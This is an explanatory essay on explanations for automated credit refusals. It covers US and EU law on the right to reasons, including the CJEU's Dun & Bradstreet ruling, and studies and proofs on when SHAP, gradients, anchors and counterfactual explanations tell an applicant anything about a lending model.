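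The second test gives some evidence that the better tools' reasons could help an applicant, since improving the named features lowered the predicted risk more than improving other features did. But this evidence is limited. A lower predicted risk may still be too high for approval, as in the invented refusal above. Also, a computer can change one feature without changing the others, whereas paying off a credit card changes several entries in a person's credit record at once.

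The study also could not test the last step, from features to reason codes. The credit bureau that supplied the data required the researchers to hide the descriptions of some features from the companies, so the companies could not translate those features into the phrases that applicants receive. A tool might identify the right features and still produce a poor notice if the lender's phrases are too vague.

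### Whether the tools agreed

If two tools give different reasons for the same refusal, at most one of the resulting notices can be completely right about what mattered most. Blattner and colleagues found that high-fidelity tools largely agreed with each other, especially once the comparison allowed for correlated features, while low-fidelity tools were more likely to contradict one another.

Even the good tools disagreed more about complex models. The main reason seems to be that these models split one fact about a borrower into many features. A traditional logistic regression might have a single input for past mortgage delinquency, while a machine-learned model uses three, for delinquencies of 30, 60 and 90 days. One tool may name the 30-day feature and another the 60-day feature. When the researchers grouped features into broader families, most disagreements disappeared.

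This is encouraging for refusal notices, which use broad categories anyway. But agreement between tools is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because two tools that use the same method could make the same mistake. Blattner and colleagues also warn that a feature identified as important partly reflects other features correlated with it, so a single feature is probably an incomplete explanation of the result. They leave policymakers to decide whether a broad category is specific enough for a particular legal requirement.

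No tool was best at everything, and the study was not meant to rank the companies. A lender therefore can't use the study to pick a tool, but it could run the same tests on its own model before choosing one. The models in the study had gone through much less testing and revision than a real lender's would, so the results may not apply exactly to lenders' models. The study also did not examine whether lenders would do better with an interpretable model.

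### Why a list of important features does not reveal discrimination

Lenders also have to consider whether a model disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or other protected group, which it can do without using the protected characteristic itself. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test" for such cases. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the test covered practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group, which lawyers call disparate impact. A lender could defend such a practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice would not serve as well.

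Reason codes are little help in explaining gaps between groups, because a feature can strongly affect individual scores without creating any gap. Suppose that in the invented lender's model, late payments move scores by 20 points on average and length of credit history moves them by 9. Suppose also that one group scores 15 points lower than another on average, with 1 point of the gap coming from late payments and 8 from credit history. Ranking features by importance would put late payments first, although credit history accounts for more than half of the gap.

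Finding the source of the gap would still not show that the model discriminates unlawfully, because credit history may predict repayment well for both groups. The effects test also depended on whether another model would predict defaults about as well with a smaller gap. Explaining the existing model cannot establish this, so someone has to build other models and compare them.

Blattner and colleagues tested both steps. Some tools were good at finding the sources of disparities. When the researchers gave each group the same distribution of the features these tools named, the disparities shrank considerably. As with refusals, the features that other tools named did no better than correlated or random ones.

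Lenders have traditionally acted on this kind of information by dropping or transforming the features that contribute most to a disparity. In the study, dropping a few such features on the companies' specific recommendations did not significantly improve fairness and made the models significantly less accurate. One likely reason is that the remaining features carry much of the same information, as when wheezing takes over part of the effect of asthma after asthma is dropped from a pneumonia model.

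Automated searches worked better. One approach, joint optimisation, includes fairness in the training objective from the start. In its general form, training makes this sum as small as possible:

L = L(default) + λ × D

L(default) is the penalty for wrong predictions of default, D measures the disparity between groups, and λ sets how much the disparity counts. Each value of λ gives a different model, so the lender can compare them and see how much accuracy it would lose with each reduction in disparity. Another approach, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the lending model's output, and penalises the lending model when those predictions are accurate.

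These methods produced menus with efficient trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Blattner and colleagues think they probably do better because they assess a wider range of features and account for fairness while the model is being built rather than afterwards. They conclude that explanations complement this kind of search but cannot replace it. Being good at explaining models did not guarantee that a company was good at finding fairer ones.

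### Federal rules in December 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusal notices for decisions that use complex algorithms, including machine learning. According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, under the circular lenders using such algorithms still had to meet the notice requirements. A lender therefore could not excuse itself by saying its model was too complicated to explain.

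The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample refusal forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The agency explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back its enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because it was still reviewing the documents.

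The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons after the withdrawal, and the commentary on reasons makes no exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have an official statement of how the rule applies to machine learning, and they are under less pressure to follow it, which is a loss for applicants. In its advice to lawyers who represent consumers, the National Consumer Law Center explains that they can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

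The CFPB changed the rules on discrimination much more. Its final rule of 22 April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, took effect on 21 July. It removes the effects test, which had been in the regulation since 1977, on the grounds that the ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes that for-profit lenders run for disadvantaged groups. The rule's summary includes no change to the duty to give reasons for a refusal. Venable notes that even before the rule took effect, the agency had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

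Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The first, National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), was filed in Washington in May, and its plaintiffs include SolasAI, one of the seven companies in the FinRegLab study. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the two sides will not finish their written arguments until 12 January 2027. The case will probably reach the Supreme Court eventually, according to the blog. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

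For now, the ECOA rules require lenders to explain individual refusals but no longer make them liable for unintended disparities. This removes a major legal incentive to search for less discriminatory models. Refusal notices cannot reveal these disparities, because each notice concerns one person and finding a disparity requires comparing groups.

Some regulators are still concerned. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November warning, linked to Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, standing in for something else, such as race. A notice that gave "rental history" as the reason for a refusal could be accurate without revealing that rental history was acting as a proxy. If nobody had intended the model to use the proxy, an applicant would find it hard to challenge its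 use under the revised Regulation B. PYMNTS adds that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

### Colorado's amended law

States can add their own requirements. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Banks will have to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If AI leads them to refuse a loan or a new account, they will have to show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes.

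With this right, an applicant whose record wrongly includes a late payment could find the error even if late payments were only the fifth most important factor and so weren't among the reason codes on the notice. But a list of several hundred data points doesn't show which ones lowered the score, so most people will probably need the federal reasons to know where to look first.

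## An Austrian credit refusal and the European right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit too poor. The customer, identified as CK in the court papers, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the firm that assessed her, had reached its result. Her case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds courts in every member state. The CJEU's judgment of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is now the main authority on what people in the EU can demand after an automated refusal.

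CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 lets them contest such a decision, give their view and have a human intervene. Only a recital, an introductory passage with no binding force of its own, mentions an explanation of the decision. Legal scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation or only a much weaker right to general information, as Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*.

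### How the case reached the Court of Justice

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the information. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough by saying that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let CK understand how the company had calculated her score. The decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused. The city considered that Dun & Bradstreet had met its duty, although the company had supplied nothing new.

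CK then sued the city. The Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert to help determine what the company should hand over. The expert listed four things: the personal data used in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex; the formula; the value CK had received for each factor; and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

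The court had good reason to want such a check. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing, but the phone company had refused her because of an assessment that she could not afford ten euros a month. A clear explanation of the score would have been useless to her, because it would not have been faithful to the assessment that led to the refusal.

### What the Court required

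The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated process works and the result in their own case. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. The Court based this on the purpose of the right, since people can't effectively contest a decision under Article 22 if they don't know the reasons for it.

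A company cannot meet the duty just by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the score it sent her, it has to explain how it reached the real assessment.

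The Court suggested that the company could explain the decision by telling the person to what extent a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. But the Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficiently clear for this kind of profiling, so a company that supplies a counterfactual cannot be sure it has done enough.

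Suppose a credit agency passes anyone with at least 60 points, and a woman scores 52, of which 4 come from the district where she lives. The agency tells her that she would have passed if she lived in a district worth 12 points. She can now object that her neighbours' debts are poor evidence of whether she can pay ten euros a month. But she still does not know whether she lost even more points because of her date of birth, or whether the agency's estimate of her risk was wrong.

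CK also has to trust that the agency's explanation is accurate. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it herself, but the CJEU did not require this. It pointed out that another part of Article 15 already lets people check that the personal data about them are correct. CK could find a wrong address this way, but not a false account of how the agency used her data.

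*Going Beyond “Computer Says No”* (2026) argues that the Court never determined what counts as meaningful information. The judges compared translations of the GDPR and found that the word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish. They treated these senses as complementary, which sets a high standard but gives companies little idea of how to meet it. According to Górski, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted explanations that gave only the overall weight of each factor across all cases. The ruling seems to exclude such explanations, since they would not tell CK why she was refused.

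### The SCHUFA ruling

The right in Article 15(1)(h) mainly concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency might therefore argue that it only calculates a number, and that the lender or phone company makes the decision. The lender might know only the number's value, so the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

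The CJEU largely closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, explains that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court had paused CK's case until this ruling. But the ruling did not settle how much the agency must explain, so the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions.

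The phrase "draws strongly" is open to dispute. A lender whose staff look at the score alongside other documents can say the score was only one consideration, and an applicant will rarely be able to prove otherwise.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had supported Dun & Bradstreet's main defence, since it generally denied people access to information that would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see.

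American courts have been more accepting of secrecy. In Górski's example, the courts allowed the algorithm behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, to stay proprietary because there were separate reasons for the decision.

The European procedure helps auditing because an authority that receives the formula and other people's scores can check whether the company's explanation is faithful, which CK could not do with a plain-language summary. The procedure is also slow and demanding. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the CJEU's answer, and the Vienna court still had to apply that answer to her case. In *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR*, the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš criticises the ruling for this burdensome balancing procedure and for excluding in-depth technical information.

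### Three European rights compared

Two newer laws also include a right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, covers consumer loans. The AI Act of 2024 covers a list of high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring and recruitment.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
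| What triggers it | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What the explanation covers | The logic of the processing, its significance and its expected consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
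| Who owes it to whom | Whoever controls the data, to the person the data concern | The lender, to the consumer | The organisation using the system, to the person affected |

The Directive is the easiest of the three for a loan applicant to use. As Górski notes, automated processing only has to be "involved", so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

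However, the Directive places the duty on the lender, which may have bought the score from an agency. Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. An applicant whose lender bought the score may have to ask the lender for an explanation under the Directive and the agency for one under the GDPR.

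*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* argues that the GDPR right concerns the logic of the system, while Article 86 concerns people's reasons for relying on its output. Those reasons should be easier to obtain, since a manager can describe them without knowing how the model works. But many people won't know or suspect that an automated system affected them, and under both laws they can't ask for an explanation until they do.

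Górski thinks that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right. This argument is persuasive for consumer loans, which the Directive covers, but it seems too broad for a case like CK's. If a clerk at the phone company had weighed her score against other information before refusing her, the decision might not have been solely automated, so the GDPR right might not have applied. An ordinary phone subscription is also probably not a credit agreement under the Directive, so Article 86 could then be her only right to an explanation. No court has yet decided the question.

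The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law from 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but that delay does not by itself move the date for Article 86. Anyone who plans to rely on the article should check the amended text.

### Górski's criticism

Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with the law but consumers are no better able to protect their interests. He reasons that developers designed most explanation methods for their own use, to find bugs and improve models. Knowing that an applicant's age contributed 40% towards a refusal may help a developer, but the applicant cannot work out from it what to do or what to argue.

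His evidence is only suggestive. In earlier studies, he and his colleagues showed lawyers the output of common explanation methods, such as text with the most influential words highlighted, and the lawyers were unsure what to make of it. Tax lawyers found such explanations quite unlike the arguments they normally work with. The studies did not include refused borrowers or test whether a different kind of explanation would have helped anyone overturn a decision.

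He would instead have lenders justify their decisions by setting out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and showing how these lead to the decision. He points out that nobody asks a judge which neurons fired during a trial, and that a judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply report that the expert has decided the matter. Similarly, a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should have to say why the score justifies refusing this applicant.

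The comparison with judges is good, but it also shows the risk in his proposal. A justification can be convincing and have little to do with how the lender reached the decision, as with the bail model whose explanation hid its use of race. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write these justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules as a safeguard. He acknowledges that such models sometimes invent facts. An applicant who contested an invented reason would be wasting their time. This is why the CJEU's requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" is valuable, and a lender's justification should have to meet it too.

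Górski and Metikoš want nearly opposite remedies. Górski considers formulas and weights useless to consumers, while Metikoš regards their exclusion as a loss for people who want to assess a system independently. They disagree less than their remedies suggest, because they have different readers in mind. CK probably could not have used the formula, but the expert in Vienna or a consumer organisation acting for many people could have.

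### The case for the right as it stands

EU law already addresses part of Górski's complaint. The CJEU has held that a bare formula is not an explanation and that people must be able to use what they receive to contest a decision. A company that sends applicants a list of unexplained weights is probably breaking this rule, and if so, the remedy is to enforce it.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that counterfactuals and similar explanations cannot show that a particular decision was wrong. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision: a mistake in the applicant's data, an important fact that the model ignored, or conflicting predictions about the applicant from equally well-supported models. They conclude that EU law already gives people some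 rights to such evidence.

An ordinary applicant can handle the first two kinds without understanding the model. Someone can ask for a copy of their data and find a debt that belongs to another person, or tell the lender about a new job that is not yet in the records.

Evidence that equally good models disagree is much harder for an applicant to get, because the lender must have built several models and kept their results. CK had something close to such evidence by accident, because Dun & Bradstreet produced two incompatible assessments of her. She could use the contradiction only because the company had sent her the favourable score.

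## What a loan applicant can conclude from an explanation

A counterfactual explanation, which the Court of Justice suggested companies could use, is a true statement about one imaginary applicant. The real applicant has to work out what it means for her. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. Her bank refuses her a loan because her balance is too low, and suggests that she raise it to $14,000 and apply again.

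The applicant decides to raise her income to $55,000 and save the extra $5,000 a year, so that she will have $14,000 when she is 34. But the bank's explanation is about someone aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. By the time she has that balance, she will be two years older than that person and earning $5,000 more.

### Three assumptions behind her plan

The plan works only if the bank's model behaves in ways the letter doesn't mention. She assumes that saving or earning more than the bank asked for can't hurt her. She also assumes the advice will still hold after small changes in her other features, such as her age. And she may assume that people like her would get the same advice, so that a friend with a similar salary and $3,000 in the bank would also need to save about $10,000 more.

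All of this is true of a model that approves anyone with at least $12,000. It can be false of a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a deep tree can ask enough of them to isolate a single past borrower. If that borrower defaulted, the forest may give a low score to anyone who happens to land in the same small group. Both models in this invented example fit the bank's letter:

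| Applicant | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Today: age 32, income $50,000, balance $4,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| The bank's letter: 32, $50,000, $14,000 | Approve | Approve |
| More savings than suggested: 32, $50,000, $16,000 | Approve | Refuse |
| Her plan: 34, $55,000, $14,000 | Approve | Refuse |
| Her friend after saving $10,000: 33, $52,000, $13,000 | Approve | Refuse |

Günther and colleagues found this behaviour in a forest of only 20 trees, trained on Californian survey data to predict whether people had a high income. For one person, working more hours than the counterfactual suggested turned the favourable prediction back into an unfavourable one. A bank might avoid such an erratic model, but the applicant can't tell from the letter whether the bank has done so.

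### When an explanation is informative

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (latest version 30 November 2026), Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation lets its reader conclude anything about a model's outputs for other people. They start with every model that the bank might be using, as far as the applicant knows. The models that give her the score she received form the set F(predict), and those that also fit the explanation form the smaller set F(explain).

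Now pick some other applicants at random, and list every combination of outputs that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if the second list is sometimes shorter than the first:

Pr( outputs possible under F(explain) on S ⊊ outputs possible under F(predict) on S ) > 0

Here S is the random sample, and ⊊ means that the first collection is a smaller part of the second. For example, a yes-or-no decision for two other applicants has four possible combinations of outcomes. If the explanation rules out approving the first and refusing the second, it is informative. It is uninformative if all four combinations remain possible for practically any two applicants, and every combination remains possible for practically any larger sample.

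This test is easy to pass, because an explanation passes even if it narrows down the model's behavior only for people almost identical to the applicant. But an explanation that only repeats her score fails, even though it is perfectly faithful, because it rules out nothing. Whether an explanation passes also depends on what she already knows. If she knows that the model is a weighted sum, learning the weights lets her determine it completely from them and her score, but hearing the weights again would add nothing if she already knew them.

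### A proof for gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, showing how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her score is 0.4, that the pass mark is 0.5, and that at her current balance an extra $1,000 adds about 0.05. She knows only that the model is smooth, meaning that it has a slope everywhere. She can then conclude nothing about other applicants, for the following reason:

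1. Pick any number of other applicants at random. If features vary continuously, the chance that someone matches her exactly is zero, so there is a gap between her and the nearest of them.
2. Take any smooth model that gives her 0.4, whatever its slope at that point. It gives the other applicants some combination of scores.
3. Change this model only inside the gap. Very close to her, copy the bank's real model, including its slope. Then join the copied part smoothly to the rest.
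4. The altered model gives her the right score and the right slope, so it fits the explanation. It gives everyone else the same scores as before.

The explanation therefore rules out no combination of scores. If the nearest applicant has $4,100, all the changes fit between $3,900 and $4,100, and the score at $5,000 can be anything.

A limit on the slope alone doesn't solve the problem, because a tiny ripple can correct the slope at one point. If the slope there is too low by d, the correction is

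(1/k) × sin( k × d × (x − x₀) )

where x₀ is her balance and k is a large number. The ripple adds nothing to her score and exactly d to the slope. It is never higher than 1/k, and the proof makes it fade out before it reaches anyone else. With a suitable choice of k and of the fading, the altered model also stays within the limit on slope.

A further limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope can change, does restore information. Suppose the slope at her balance is s and can change by at most β for each extra $1,000. After t thousand dollars, the slope is still at least s − βt. Adding up these slopes gives

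new score ≥ 0.4 + s × t − β × t² / 2

With s = 0.05 and β = 0.01, her score is certain to be above 0.4 for any increase of less than $10,000. It is certain to reach the pass mark of 0.5 for increases between about $2,800 and $7,200. The explanation is informative because it rules out a model in which saving more lowers her score, which was still possible before.

If β is 0.1 instead, the largest rise the formula guarantees is 0.0125, at an increase of $500. The explanation is still informative in the formal sense, but she can't use it to plan for a loan. She also needs the bank to tell her the value of β, because she can't work it out from the gradient.

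### Results for SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other common explanations, including anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "balance under $5,000 and age under 35", reported with its precision, the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. For counterfactuals, the result depends on whether the explanation gives the closest input that changes the decision or any input that does.

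| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even with a limit on slope | Slope and curvature both have known limits |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | The model is a decision tree of any depth |
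| Counterfactual: any changed input | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the slope has one and the bank also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual: closest changed input | – | The model is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the model's outputs for people who share at least one feature value with her. A tree of unlimited depth can put every other sampled applicant in a group too small to include anyone who shares a feature value with her. The scores of those other applicants can then vary freely without changing her SHAP values.

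SHAP remains uninformative even for an additive model if the model's curves can have any number of jumps. In the pneumonia model, the SHAP value for an 86-year-old gives only one point on the age curve, and if the curve can jump anywhere, you can't infer its height at 85 from that point. These proofs assume that features vary continuously, but many credit features, such as the number of late payments, take only a few values. Other applicants will often share some of these values exactly, and the proofs don't directly cover that case.

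The closest changed input is informative because anyone closer to the applicant than that input must get the same decision she did. If a $14,000 increase really is the closest change that would get her approved, smaller increases would not have been enough. But she learns only which changes would fail, and the closest changed input is at the edge of what the bank would approve, so a small change in the wrong direction can turn the approval into a denial. In practice, software usually searches for a nearby input without guaranteeing that it is the closest, so the letter she receives is normally uninformative about other inputs unless she knows that the model is simple.

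Collecting more letters doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). A sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation within its own tiny region.

The main weakness of this theory is that it counts only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. A model could behave normally everywhere except in a small gap around one 32-year-old woman, but a bank is very unlikely to get such a model by training on ordinary data. An explanation could therefore be good evidence about the model without proving anything. Günther and colleagues leave this probabilistic reasoning to future work, so researchers have to test by experiment whether explanations of real models are good evidence.

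### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tested whether someone can use an attribution to decide if increasing a feature will raise or lower a model's output. They also proved a theorem about this use, which covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the output and a baseline such as the average. Second, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's function.

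If a model uses only one feature, such as savings, the applicant's SHAP value is her score minus the average score. If she scores 0.4 and the average is 0.6, the value is −0.2, whether saving more would raise her score or lower it. With many features, someone can still build a model that behaves in any chosen way for people similar to her and gives her any chosen attribution, by adjusting its outputs for people very different from her.

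The theorem measures success by two rates. Sensitivity is the share of one kind of model that a test identifies correctly, such as those in which the output falls, and specificity is the share of the other kind. Each is the rate in the worst case, and for any test that uses only the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such test is guaranteed to beat a coin. The theorem applies only to model types, such as neural networks, that are flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated an average instead of a worst case for one much simpler family of curves, and the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them.

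They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of which concerned credit approval. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions pointed in the right direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as gradients and LIME, did much better on some tabular datasets but not others. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

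The FinRegLab study is consistent with this, even though improving the features that the better tools named did lower the predicted risk of default. The researchers used the tools only to choose the features. They already knew which direction was favourable, since fewer late payments are better than more. An applicant can reasonably use a list of reasons for refusal in the same way, as long as she does not take the sign of a SHAP value as advice about whether to raise or lower a feature.

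Changing the input and running the model again is a more reliable way to find out how the model responds to a change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to detect whether changing a feature by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, if the model's slope has a known limit. By their formula, five runs give a 92% chance of detection for one feature. For ten features together, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The applicant with the savings plan needs only one run, for someone aged 34 with $55,000 and $14,000, but the bank would have to let her try it.

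### Using an explanation to contest a refusal

The applicant might instead believe that the bank was wrong to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this case from recourse, in which people accept the decision and look for a way to change it. They argue that common explanations cannot prove the bank's refusal wrong, even if her intuitions about lending are correct.

Suppose the bank refused the applicant with $4,000 but would have approved her with $4,200. She might argue that people so similar deserve the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval at $4,200. Similar people also don't always deserve the same decision, since a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

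LIME gives even weaker grounds for complaint. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, which seems absurd. If LIME's approximation is accurate enough, the model's estimate is wrong for at least one applicant like her. But the error may be too small to change the decision on anyone's loan, let alone hers. Anchors can show that at least one decision in cases like hers is wrong, but not which one.

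Disagreement among equally good models is better evidence. Suppose the bank trains ten models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and seven refuse her while three approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least three models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. She could reasonably ask for a human review on that basis, though it does not prove that she should get the loan. Even if all ten models agreed, they could all be wrong, because models trained on the same flawed records can make the same mistake.

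Freiesleben and colleagues also want lenders to let applicants run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. They intend this mainly for people whose records contain errors. If an applicant can prove that the bank had her income wrong, and the model approves her with the correct figure, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. The same access would let the 32-year-old test her savings plan before spending two years on it.

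Freiesleben and colleagues defend considering facts that the model ignored by proving that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it uses additional information. That argument is less convincing when applicants choose what to send, since they will mostly send facts that help them. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that cases where the two sides' interests conflict raise open questions. They also acknowledge that supporting applicants' challenges could be costly for lenders and could expose trade secrets, but reply that a lender unable to support them perhaps should not automate the decision.

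### How much data an outside auditor needs

So far we have assumed that the bank is honest, but a bank can also deliberately give misleading explanations. An outside auditor could try to detect this by comparing many applicants' decisions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied how much data this check requires when each explanation is presented as describing the model in a region around one person.

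Their method splits the data in half. For each person in the first half, the auditor finds people in the second half who fall within that person's region, and checks whether the explanation correctly describes the model's outputs for them. How much data this needs depends mainly on the size of the regions. If a region contains one applicant in 100, then 10,000 records will include about 100 people from it, but if it contains one in 100,000, they will probably include nobody.

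Complex models are especially hard to audit this way because a simple explanation usually fits them only over a short distance, so an honest provider has to use small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg add that passing the check is not enough reason to trust the explanations, because a good explanation should have other properties besides agreement with the model. An ordinary counterfactual letter does not state a region, so the auditor can check only the single case it describes.

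### An explanation card for a German loan applicant

Explanation cards are a proposed way to supply this missing information. A card gives the usual explanation and plainly states where that explanation holds, so the provider has to spell out what the reader may conclude. Günther and colleagues made one from a set of German credit records and a decision tree. The card's advice to their applicant, who has no savings, is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks.

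| What the applicant wants to know | What the card states |
|---|---|
| Can I save more than 100 marks? | Yes |
| What else must stay the same? | The applicant must not open a checking account |
| What doesn't matter? | Housing and any other loans |
| What might change the decision? | Other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants |
| Who else would get this advice? | Similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved |

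The line about the checking account could save the applicant from an expensive mistake, since someone opening a savings account might well open a checking account at the same time. The bank might still approve the loan in that case, but the card's advice would no longer come with a guarantee.

Such a card is easy to produce for a decision tree. The path to each final group is a list of conditions, such as "savings above 100 marks" and "no checking account", and everyone who meets them gets the same decision. The researchers used standard software to find a counterfactual, then listed the conditions of the group it belongs to. To find people who would get the same advice, they shifted those conditions back by the suggested change and kept only the people who were also in the applicant's original group.

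Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a region of this kind is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. A promise that more savings will also be enough if everything else stays the same is not informative by itself, because a randomly chosen applicant almost never matches on everything else. The 32-year-old needs a region that includes her at 34. A card stating that the advice holds for ages 30 to 36, incomes above $48,000 and balances of at least $14,000 would cover her plan. If the region were only a few months and a few hundred dollars wide, she would at least know not to rely on the advice.

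The same group designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. In their example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while patients of 53 have values around zero, so a doctor might conclude that the patient's predicted risk would rise with age. In a similar plot for another patient, the SHAP values also rose with age, but the predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only that patient's age. The card therefore shows how the predictions for the patient's 50 nearest neighbours change when their ages change. If the results vary widely, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP values as the effect of ageing.

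To produce these cards, providers would have to examine the model around each applicant and design a separate card for each explanation method and kind of reader, although templates can automate the wording. Exact conditions such as "under 26.5 years" also reveal part of the model, which a lender may regard as a trade secret.

The German example is also an easy case, because a lender with a small enough decision tree could show people the tree. A lender using a random forest can be certain that the output is constant only where the conditions from all the trees hold at once, and that region may be tiny. Finding larger regions would require further analysis.

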